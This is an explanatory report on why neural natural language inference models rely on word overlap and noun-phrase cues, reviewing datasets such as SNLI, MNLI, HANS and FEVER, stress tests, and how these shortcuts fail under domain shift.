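# Why neural entailment models lean on word overlap and noun phrases, and why this fails in new domains

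## What is natural language inference, and what counts as a shortcut in it?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of texts by whether one, the hypothesis, follows from the other, the premise. Older papers call it recognising textual entailment. Researchers mostly treat it as a test of language understanding, because a perfect score seems to require knowledge of word meaning, grammar, reference and the world. But neural networks trained on NLI often score well by relying on surface cues, chiefly how many words the two texts share and which nouns and names appear in them. Their accuracy tends to fall when the texts come from a new domain.

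Entailment in this sense is looser than logical proof. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the rulebook for an evaluation by the US standards institute, repeats the usual definition from Dagan and colleagues (2006), in which a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may draw on common knowledge.

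### The labels

Most datasets use three labels. To explain them to crowd workers, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise leaves open whether it is true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

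The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same dogs. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which conflict only if they describe the same boat. To resolve this ambiguity, Bowman and colleagues tied both sentences of a pair to a single photograph.

Fact verification is the same task, with the premise called the evidence, the hypothesis called the claim, and the labels called supports, refutes and not enough information. The main difference, as Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) point out in *FEVER*, is that a verification system must find its evidence in a large collection of documents before making the inference. They also meant "not enough information" strictly. Under their guidelines, the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute the claim that Shakira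 is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships.

### The datasets

Six datasets supply most of the evidence about shortcuts.

- SNLI, the Stanford corpus of Bowman and colleagues, has about 570,000 pairs. The premises are captions of Flickr photographs. Some 2,500 crowd workers, who saw the caption but not the photo, wrote one hypothesis for each label.
- MNLI repeats the procedure across ten genres, among them fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 pairs, again with hypotheses from crowd workers.
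- ANLI is adversarial. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowd workers to write hypotheses that a strong model would label wrongly, and had other people check the labels. They ran three rounds against successively stronger models. The premises come from Wikipedia, with news, fiction and other sources added in the third round.
- FEVER has 185,445 claims. Thorne and colleagues gave annotators sentences from Wikipedia, from which they wrote claims and then altered them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one entity for another. The labelling was a separate step.
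- The Fake News Challenge set (FNC) pairs headlines with whole news articles. The headlines come from journalists on a rumour-tracking project called Emergent, who, according to *Transfer Learning from Transformers to Fake News Challenge Stance Detection (FNC-1) Task* (2019), summarised each article in a headline. The challenge's organisers then matched headlines with articles and labelled the pairs agree, disagree, discuss or unrelated.
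- MedNLI takes its premises from the medical histories in hospital notes. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, had four clinicians write the hypotheses, which gave 14,049 pairs.

Comparing FNC with FEVER requires mapping FNC's four labels onto FEVER's three. In *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019) equate agree with supports and disagree with refutes, and fold discuss and unrelated into not enough information. The mapping is rough, because a neutral hypothesis in SNLI is at least about the same photograph, whereas an unrelated FNC article is about something else.

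In SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and MedNLI the writer knew the label before writing the hypothesis. This turns out to matter a good deal.

### The models

Word-alignment networks were among the early neural models for these datasets. The best known, the Decomposable Attention model, matches words in the hypothesis with words in the premise and ignores their order. Recurrent networks such as ESIM read each text word by word and carry a running summary forward, so word order can affect the result. Fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa learn first from large amounts of unlabelled text and then from labelled inference pairs. Prompted large language models usually don't get this second round of training. The researcher writes an instruction, adds the pair, and takes the model's one-word answer as the label.

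Accuracy on MNLI rose from 72.0% for the Decomposable Attention model and 74.1% for ESIM (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*) to 90.8% for RoBERTa (Nie and colleagues). Prompted models vary more in accuracy. Eight of them scored between 67% and 89% in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026).

The value of such a score depends on how the model reached it. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the training distribution but does not follow the meaning of the texts. A single correct answer cannot show which rule produced it, so detecting a shortcut requires pairs on which the rule and the meaning give different answers.

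### Word overlap

Word overlap is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

overlap = (words of the hypothesis that also occur in the premise) ÷ (all words of the hypothesis)

The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor." All five words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, so overlap is 5/5, or 1. The hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" has the same overlap, but the premise does not entail it. This second pair comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* introduces HANS, a test set built around such cases, and uses the pair to illustrate what this report calls the overlap rule, which predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

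The two hypotheses contain exactly the same words, so any measure that ignores word order gives them the same score. A network that ignores word order must also give them the same label, however much data it trains on.

Low overlap is no more reliable as a guide. In the dogs example, the entailed hypothesis shares one of its four words with the premise ("are"), the contradiction shares two of seven, and the neutral hypothesis shares three of eight. Ranking them by overlap would put the neutral hypothesis first and the entailed one last.

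Still, word overlap is real evidence of entailment. People who restate something tend to reuse its words, especially its names. A shortened sentence also usually remains true if the original is true. For example, if angry tourists helped the lawyer, then tourists helped the lawyer. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI are fully contained in their premise when both are treated as bags of words, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three labels are about equally common, about 96% of hypotheses with full overlap are entailments. But such hypotheses make up only about 3% of the dataset, so a rule that applies only to full overlap cannot by itself explain a high score on SNLI. A model that relies on overlap more broadly must also be using partial overlap.

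In FNC, word overlap is instead a very good way to tell related pairs from unrelated ones. The organisers made the unrelated pairs by randomly matching headlines and articles from different topics. These pairs make up 72.8% of the data (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018, *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*). The three top systems reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.99 on the unrelated class, but none passed 0.16 on the disagree class, where the estimated human ceiling was 0.67. This is partly because disagreeing articles are rare in the training data. But an article that denies a story also has to name the people and places in it, so its overlap with the headline can be as high as that of an article that confirms it.

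Models go wrong when they rely on overlap alone. An early sign of trouble came with SNLI, where Bowman and colleagues report that all their models labelled "A man bit a dog" as entailed by a sentence about a man whom a German shepherd dog is biting. Four of the five words in that hypothesis occur in the premise. Bowman and colleagues attributed the error to the models' tendency to treat paired sentences as having parallel subjects. This explanation differs slightly from word overlap, and one example cannot decide between the two.

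### Noun identity

A noun identity cue is a learned link between a particular noun or name and a label, regardless of what the texts say. It differs from word overlap, which is a relation between two texts. In early experiments on fact verification, Suntwal and colleagues noticed that 31 of the 34 statements containing the phrase "American Author" belonged to the same class. A model that learns this link can label a new claim about an American author without using the evidence, and it will often be right as long as the data have the same imbalance.

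Changing a name consistently in both texts is one way to tell the two cues apart. Suntwal and colleagues discuss the claim "With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service", paired with evidence that the A380 "entered commercial service on 25 October 2007 with Singapore Airlines". Eight of the claim's nine words, all but "Airbus", occur in the evidence. If "Turkish Airlines" replaces "Singapore Airlines" in both texts, overlap is still 8/9, so the overlap rule gives the same verdict, but any link the model had learned between Singapore Airlines and a label no longer applies.

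The two cues are easy to confuse because a noun that appears in both texts can serve as either. A model may give great weight to "Singapore Airlines" because the name appears in both texts or because it was associated with a label in the training data, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

The SNLI paper gives a rough estimate of how much each kind of information helped an early classifier. Bowman and colleagues' classifier reached 50.4% accuracy, where chance is about 33%, using only word overlap, a related matching score and the difference in length. It reached 78.2% when they added features for particular words and word pairs. The gain of about 28 points shows that particular words give a classifier much more information to use, whether legitimately or as a shortcut. It doesn't measure how much the classifier relied on particular nouns, because the added features also cover verbs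 and negations, and some of them capture real relations of meaning.

### The hypothesis-only classifier

In 2018, two groups measured how much the words in a hypothesis reveal about its label. They used a hypothesis-only classifier, a model that predicts the label without seeing the premise. If the label could be predicted only from the relation between the two texts, such a model should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

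Gururangan and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%, and between 52% and 54% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, removed the premise from a recurrent network and got similar results, with 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. Their model beat the guessing baseline on six of ten datasets.

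The clues came from how workers wrote sentences to fit an assigned label. Poliak and colleagues computed the share of each word's occurrences that fall under each label. In SNLI, "Nobody" appeared under contradiction every time, "asleep" 91% of the time and "cat" 84%. A worker who needs a false caption for a picture of some activity can write that the person is asleep. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that "cat", a noun identity cue, comes from the many dog photographs in the source, since the quickest way to contradict a caption about a dog is to write about a cat. The instructions may also have contributed, since the sample entailment about the dogs contains "animals" and "outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became markers of entailment.

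FEVER has a similar weakness. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) reports that Schuster and colleagues (2019) found negation in a claim is so strongly associated with the "refutes" label that a system given only the claim performed as well as one that also had the evidence.

To test whether ordinary models use these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong, then ran full models on both. The Decomposable Attention model scored 92.4% on the first group and 69.4% on the second, which suggests that it relied heavily on the clues. But it must have used the premise too, because 69.4% is about twice the chance rate, on pairs where the hypothesis tends to mislead.

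A classifier can succeed without seeing the premise by using knowledge about the world, not just quirks of the data. One dataset in the Poliak study tests whether things are sentient, and the classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Poliak and colleagues put such knowledge in a separate category from statistical accidents, though using it still isn't inference from a premise.

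ANLI was in part a response to these results, and it reduced but did not eliminate the problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier on each dataset and got 54.3% on MNLI and 42% to 43% on the three ANLI rounds, where chance is 33%.

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot test for the word-overlap shortcut, because it is given only the hypothesis, and measuring overlap also requires the premise. Even if the classifier does no better than chance on a dataset, another model could still score well on it by counting the words that the premise and hypothesis share.

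### Domain shift

Domain shift is a difference between the texts a model was trained on and the texts it is later used or tested on. A test is in-domain if its texts come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-domain otherwise. The texts may differ in subject, vocabulary, sentence length, how people produced the hypotheses, or how common each label is. For example, 55% of claims in FEVER's training set are labeled "supported", while only 7.4% of FNC pairs are labeled "agree".

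Some domain shifts barely lower accuracy. Williams and colleagues built MNLI with five genres in the training data and five only in the test data. ESIM scored 72.3% on the training genres and 72.1% on the new ones. When trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, the same model scored 60.7%, while a version trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. The new MNLI genres changed the subject matter but not the collection method, so any regularities the method leaves in the hypotheses presumably carried over.

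A change of domain affects noun-phrase cues and word overlap differently. A learned link between "American Author" and a label is useless in hospital notes, where the phrase hardly ever appears, and harmful in any collection where the phrase goes with a different label. Word overlap can be computed in any domain, but how well it predicts the label changes. In one MedNLI pair, the premise reports that "ALT, AST, and lactate were elevated", and the hypothesis is "patient has abnormal lfts", meaning liver function tests. A clinician labelled the pair an entailment, although the two sentences have no words in common.

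## How do we know that models rely on word overlap?

Ordinary test sets contain very few pairs for which the overlap rule gives the wrong label. In SNLI they are so rare that a model could get them all wrong and lose almost no accuracy. Researchers have therefore written such pairs from scratch, altered existing pairs, or sorted very large datasets to find them.

### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues wrote theirs from scratch. HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, targets three rules.

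- The overlap rule accepts any hypothesis built from words of the premise. It fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors."
- The subsequence rule accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced."
- The constituent rule accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept."

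The rules are nested, because a clause of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run contains only words from the premise. To distinguish the rules, McCoy and colleagues made sure no example written for a broader rule also fell under a narrower one.

Each rule has ten templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A template is a pair of sentence frames with slots for words. For example, "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and "The [noun 2] [verb]" can become "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran." A program filled each of the 30 templates 1,000 times to make 30,000 sentence pairs, half of them entailments.

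McCoy and colleagues chose nouns for HANS that make plausible subjects and objects for the verbs, such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "judge". Otherwise, a model could correctly reject a sentence like "The book read the student" just because books don't read. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in every construction the templates need, so that models wouldn't fail just because a construction was unfamiliar. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model trained only on examples of "believe" before a noun phrase would have little basis for recognizing this.

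The vocabulary also helps separate the effect of word overlap from the effect of particular nouns. The templates for both labels use mostly the same nouns, so learning to associate "lawyer" with one label would not help a model tell the labels apart.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, instead of MNLI's three, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in its examples. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which points to neutral, but most readers would take the sentence to suggest that the actor didn't. McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the two labels' probabilities instead, or merging the labels before training, made little difference.

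### What the models did on HANS

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: Decomposable Attention, ESIM, BERT, and SPINN, a network that receives each sentence and its grammatical tree. The table gives their accuracy in percent. "Right" marks the HANS pairs for which the rule's answer, entailment, is correct, and "wrong" marks the pairs for which it is incorrect.

| Model | MNLI | Overlap, right | Subsequence, right | Constituent, right | Overlap, wrong | Subsequence, wrong | Constituent, wrong |
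|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT's errors on HANS are systematic, although its average over the six columns, about 55%, looks like guessing on a test with two equally common labels. A model that guessed would score about 50% in every column, or about 67% on the non-entailments if it guessed evenly among its three original labels, because two of the three count as correct. To score 4%, a model has to give the same wrong answer 96 times in 100. Nearly all of BERT's errors are answers of "entailment" where the correct label is non-entailment, as the rules predict.

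Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it could not have done well on many of these pairs. ESIM reads words in order and could in principle have done better, but it did not.

BERT's 16% on the overlap templates averages very uneven scores. It got 0% on subject-object swaps, 0% on passives, 18% on relative clauses, 25% on prepositional phrases and 39% on conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists." The 39% suggests that BERT learned something about "and", but probably less than the score implies. BERT answered "entailment" for 61% of these conjunction pairs, but for only 77% of the conjunction pairs where the hypothesis does follow, against 98% to 100% on the other entailment templates for this rule. Much of the 39% therefore seems to come from BERT answering "entailment" less often for conjunctions in general.

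In conditional sentences, BERT correctly judged about half the time that the clause after "if" or "unless" does not follow from the sentence. When the test was whether the main clause follows, it scored 0%, accepting "The doctors resigned" from "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned." BERT may have learned to sometimes reject a clause that comes straight after "unless" without learning how the word affects the rest of the sentence.

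Figures for single templates need some caution, because *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports accuracy on subject-object swaps ranging from 0% to 66.2% across 100 training runs of BERT. The gap between entailments and non-entailments has persisted in later tests. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reports that BERT, averaged over three training runs, scored 98.5% on HANS's entailments and 29.3% on its non-entailments. RoBERTa scored 98.5% and 48.2%, so it accepted nearly every hypothesis that follows and about half of those that don't. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports overall HANS accuracy of about 52% for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa, which suggests that the stronger encoder is less prone to the error but not free of it.

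The models' errors on HANS probably don't come just from the difficulty of its sentences. McCoy and colleagues tested people on a sample, and 95 crowd workers scored 76% while three linguists scored 97%. Workers from the same pool had reached 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so difficulty alone evidently doesn't push people towards "entailment". BERT can also learn to handle these sentences, since it got nearly everything right after training on data that included HANS-like pairs.

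### What template sentences cannot show

The 30,000 pairs cover only thirty constructions, and a model that fails on one construction will tend to fail on a thousand nearly identical pairs. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the choice of constructions. McCoy and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why BERT did worse on the subsequence pairs than on the constituent pairs.

HANS also cannot show how often a model would go wrong on ordinary text, where sentences like "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" are rare. A score of 4% on pairs with such sentences is good evidence that a model follows a rule on them, but we can infer very little from it about how many of the model's errors elsewhere come from that rule.

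I think the most serious gap is that every HANS pair has full overlap.

A model that answers "entailment" because of word overlap would get the same scores as one that does so for any short, unfamiliar sentence. BERT shows the same imbalance on a separate set of comparative sentences about cats and dogs, where McCoy and colleagues found that it labeled all the entailments correctly but only 28% of the short non-entailments. But those pairs also have full overlap, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations either.

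### Sorting errors by overlap and true label

To tell these explanations apart, we also need pairs with low overlap. We can sort all test pairs into cells by overlap and true label, then count the errors in each cell. In the invented figures below, three models each label 400 pairs, 100 per cell, and each makes 80 errors, so all three have an accuracy of 80%.

| Overlap | True label | Errors, model A | Errors, model B | Errors, model C |
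|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Entailment | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| High | Non-entailment | 38 | 20 | 38 |
| Low | Entailment | 35 | 20 | 35 − 33 = 2 |
| Low | Non-entailment | 5 | 20 | 38 |

Model A relies on overlap. It predicts entailment too often when overlap is high and too rarely when overlap is low, and 73 of its 80 errors are of these two kinds. Model B's errors are unrelated to overlap. Model C tends to predict entailment whatever the overlap. HANS has only the two high-overlap rows, where models A and C look identical.

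Rajaee and colleagues did this kind of count on real models. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, tested them on all of SNLI, and sorted the test pairs by word overlap. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 to under 1 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
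| 0.6 to under 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.4 to under 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 to under 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0, under 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The top row shows the HANS result again, this time on sentences that people wrote. Both models accept almost any hypothesis with full overlap, including "The young man is giving the old man a hug" when the premise has a young lady giving the hug. But this row is based on few non-entailments, and Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI's labels are noisy in such rare groups.

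BERT's accuracy on non-entailments rises from 13.3% with full overlap to 83.0% when the hypothesis contains a little new material. A model that simply counted shared words should not improve this much, since eleven shared words out of twelve is nearly as many as twelve. More likely, the models compare the words of the two texts fairly well but make little use of their order. If the premise has two men in wheelchairs and the hypothesis has two women, the models can detect the difference from the new word. With full overlap, they can tell only from word order that the hypothesis doesn't follow. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that HANS covers a narrower problem than researchers had assumed.

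### The reverse error

The lower rows of the same table show the opposite mistake. As overlap falls, the models miss more true entailments, and in the worst row BERT misses 44.5% of them. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", but the two sentences have no words in common. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias, and it affects a much wider range of overlap than the error HANS tests for.

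Some of the missed entailments with low overlap may come from missing knowledge rather than a rule about overlap, because an entailment with few shared words usually requires the model to know, for example, that a couple are people or that poker is a card game. Non-entailments with low overlap are often easy because the hypothesis describes something else. Accuracy on entailments also rises slightly when overlap drops to zero, which a strict "less overlap, less entailment" rule would not predict. The table shows that the errors correlate with overlap, but to show that overlap causes them, a researcher has to change the overlap and see whether the model's answer changes.

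Before this count, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues had already seen both errors in the work reported in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). They read a sample of 100 mistakes that a recurrent network made on MNLI and attributed 29% to word overlap, counting both false entailments at high overlap and false neutrals at low overlap. This was the largest category, but the figure depends on the readers' judgement of why the model went wrong, and they found no obvious cause for another 26%.

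### Changing one word

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from SNLI's training data and made each hypothesis by replacing a single word or short noun phrase. "A little girl is very sad" becomes "A little girl is very unhappy", an entailment that shares five of its six words with the premise. "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", a contradiction under SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same event. Every replacement word occurs somewhere in SNLI's training data, so none of the vocabulary was new to the models. Crowd workers checked the labels.

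The resulting test, called Breaking NLI, has 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral. Estimated human accuracy is higher on it than on SNLI (94.1% against 87.7%), but the models' accuracy was much lower. Decomposable Attention fell from 84.7% on SNLI to 51.9%, ESIM from 87.9% to 65.6%, and a stacked recurrent encoder from 86.0% to 62.2%.

The results for synonyms suggest that the models rely on word overlap. The three models scored 97.5%, 99.7% and 86.1% on them, while a simple program that looked the words up in WordNet, a hand-built database of word relations, scored only 70.5%. The same models scored 41.6%, 70.4% and 58.2% on one set of antonyms, so they are unlikely to be that good at recognising synonyms. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the models accepted the synonym pairs because nearly all the other words matched.

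But overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that always answered "entailment" would score 12% on this test, and all three did far better. ESIM's accuracy on contradictions was 40.2% when the two swapped words had never appeared on opposite sides of a training contradiction, and 98.5% when they had done so at least 100 times, although overlap was high in both cases. Decomposable Attention did worse the more similar its stored representations of the two words were, with accuracy falling from 46.2% to 20.2%. I think these figures suggest that the models tend to predict entailment when two sentences look alike, unless they have learned that the particular pair of words conflicts.

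That kind of learned conflict, unlike a noun identity cue, links a pair of words, one in each text, to a label, so the model needs both texts to use it.

Naik and colleagues ran a similar test on MNLI sentences, swapping words for their antonyms so that "I love the Cinderella story" became "I hate the Cinderella story." Five of their six models scored between 6% and 15% on sentences from the training genres, well below the 33% expected from guessing, and on average 86.4% of the errors were false entailments. The swap doesn't always produce a real contradiction, but at least two of three annotators accepted the label in 86% of a sample, so bad labels are far too rare to explain such low scores.

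### Lowering the overlap

Naik and colleagues also did the opposite, lowering the overlap by adding "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. The phrase is always true, so it cannot change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) gives the example of the premise "Then he ran" and the hypothesis "He ran like an athlete." Two of the hypothesis's five words occur in the premise, an overlap of 0.40. Adding the four words lowers it to two out of nine, or 0.22.

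Accuracy fell for all six models. The model that did best on the original data dropped from 74.2% to 47.2%, and the most robust model dropped from 73.7% to 58.3%. False neutrals made up a larger share of the errors, rising from 32.9% to 84.7% for the most robust model. This is what we would expect if the models used low overlap to predict that the hypothesis does not follow. People had little trouble with the phrase, and their labels matched the original ones 91% of the time.

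However, "and true is true" is a strange way to end a sentence, so it may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to overlap. In another test, Naik and colleagues added the same phrase five times to the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. This cannot lower the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise, yet accuracy fell again, and three of the six models did worse than when the phrase was in the hypothesis. Naik and colleagues count this as lower similarity between the texts, which is fair if a model compares them in both directions. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) gives another reason to doubt that overlap explains the drop. Its classifier with hand-made features for word overlap and negation lost little accuracy on the stress tests, when it should have lost a lot.

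Ravuru and Srivastava used less conspicuous edits. They had one language model rewrite MNLI pairs to remove a particular surface cue without changing the label, and a second model check the label. Then they measured how much the edit lowered a classifier's probability for the label that goes with the cue. Three of their ten cues were forms of word overlap, and all three passed the test for both BERT and RoBERTa. Several cues based on words such as "never" passed only for BERT. Of 100 edits checked, 94 kept the correct label.

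This is the most direct evidence that word overlap itself changes the models' answers on ordinary sentences. It probably overstates the size of the effect, because an editor can only remove shared words by replacing them, and the new words may themselves make a model less confident. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat their figures as upper bounds.

### How far overlap alone gives the label away

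These tests all examine models, but the overlap rule can also be tested directly on a dataset, without a model, much as the hypothesis-only classifier measures what the hypothesis alone reveals about the label. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, June 2026) did this for a new dataset about Southeast Asian culture. A language model wrote the pairs from Wikipedia topics, and native speakers from eight countries checked them.

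Their baseline measures overlap as the number of words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It labels the pairs with the highest overlap entailment, the middle ones contradiction, and the lowest neutral. On the unfiltered data, this rule reached an F1 score of 56.95 out of 100, averaged over the labels in proportion to their frequency. Guessing among three equally common labels would give about 33. The instructions to the language model had forbidden high overlap between a premise and its entailed hypothesis, so the cue is evidently hard to keep out.

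Chomphooyod and colleagues then filtered out pairs that a simple word-based classifier or an existing NLI model could already solve. Pairs that passed at the first attempt form the normal set, where the overlap rule still scored 54.09. Pairs that passed only after rewriting form the hard set, where it scored 39.66. They attribute the drop to their filtering and rewriting. But hypothesis length became a stronger cue. A rule based on length alone scored 39.02 on the normal set and 54.04 on the hard set, an increase they attribute to the hard set's surplus of entailments.

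The 17 models that Chomphooyod and colleagues tested also did worse on the hard set, falling on average from 84.05 to 70.88 in English. The drop could come from the loss of the overlap cue or from the greater cultural knowledge that the hard pairs require, and the comparison cannot separate the two. One prompted model, a version of Google's Gemma adapted to Southeast Asian languages, showed a more specific sign of the reverse error. When prompted to reason step by step, it labelled 214 English contradictions neutral, up from 145. In the example Chomphooyod and colleagues give, the model tries to match words in the premise with words in the hypothesis, finds no match, and answers neutral.

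## Why does training teach the overlap rule, and where does it sit in the network?

Models could learn the overlap rule because it often gives the right label in the training data, because their design makes it easy to learn, or both. The data are easier to examine, since anyone can count how often the rule is right.

### How often the rule is right in MNLI

McCoy and colleagues found that the overlap rule gives the right label for 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training set and the wrong one for 261. Its precision, the share of its predictions that are correct, is therefore

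2,158 ÷ (2,158 + 261) = 89.2%

Always answering "entailment" would be right about a third of the time. The narrower overlap rules are right about 95% of the time on the pairs they apply to. For the rule about unbroken runs of words, 1,274 pairs support it and 72 contradict it. For the rule about complete grammatical units, 1,004 support it and 58 contradict it.

The 261 exceptions make up only 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right without learning anything about word order, by using a second shortcut and answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. The other 128 exceptions make up about one in 3,000 training pairs. One of them pairs "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

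Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted almost the same data again by label. Among pairs with full overlap, they found 2,139 entailments, 172 contradictions and only 69 neutral pairs.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would have this gap, because the exceptions are rare even in MNLI, which covers several genres. This seems plausible, since a worker who needs a false or uncertain statement can add new information and has little reason to rearrange the words already there.

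### Why the loss gives little reason to learn word order

For each training pair, the model assigns a probability to each label. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose a model ignores word order but has learned the right odds for pairs with full overlap. By Zhang and Pavlick's counts, these are about 90% entailment, 7% contradiction and 3% neutral. Its average loss on such pairs would be

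−(0.899 ln 0.899 + 0.072 ln 0.072 + 0.029 ln 0.029) ≈ 0.39

Pairs with full overlap make up 0.61% of the training set, so they add about 0.39 × 0.0061 = 0.0024 to the average loss. Perfect use of word order on these pairs could lower the average loss by at most that amount. For comparison, a model that gives equal probability to the three labels has an average loss of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Word order can also help when the overlap is partial, so 0.0024 understates its value. But in those pairs the hypothesis contains at least one word that isn't in the premise, and that word often gives the model enough information to predict the label.

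The exceptions also appear infrequently during training. Models often train on batches of 32 pairs, adjusting their weights after each batch. With batches of this size, an exception appears about once every 47 batches, and one without the negation pattern about once every 96. For each exception without that pattern, the model sees about 17 pairs that support the rule. A large network may also be able to memorise the few exceptions, which would lower the loss without teaching it anything general.

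MNLI's development set has 9,815 pairs. If exceptions to the overlap rule are as common there as in the training set, only six or seven of those pairs break it.

The pairs supporting the rule are also rare, which is a problem for this account. Only 1.6% of MNLI's entailments have full overlap, so training hardly rewards the rule directly. More likely, models learn to match words between the texts because this helps with nearly every pair, and they treat an unmatched word as evidence against entailment. When every word has a match, they lack that evidence and predict entailment. This fits BERT's scores on SNLI non-entailments, which are much better when overlap is slightly less than full.

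Zhang and Pavlick also tested the effect of training data that fit the rule more closely. They used one copy of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to generate MNLI-style pairs, then trained another copy further on them. In one version of the new data, every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the HANS overlap pairs that break the rule then fell towards zero. Unselected synthetic data had no such consistent effect, although full overlap was more than twice as common there as in MNLI. The rule's precision was about 92% in those data and 90% in MNLI, so they added little evidence for the rule.

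### Is the architecture to blame?

The architecture is clearly part of the problem for the Decomposable Attention model, which ignores word order. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data, it still scored only 26% on the overlap pairs that break the rule. ESIM went from 1% to 100% on the same pairs, so it could learn the distinction but had not learned it from MNLI.

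BERT's results support the same conclusion. McCoy and colleagues cite Goldberg (2019), where BERT did well at subject-verb agreement, a task that requires at least telling a verb's subject from its object. Yet their BERT scored 0% on the subject-object swaps in HANS. They think training on MNLI is unlikely to have erased BERT's grammatical information, since MNLI is tiny next to BERT's pretraining data. BERT probably still had the information but hadn't learned that it matters for entailment.

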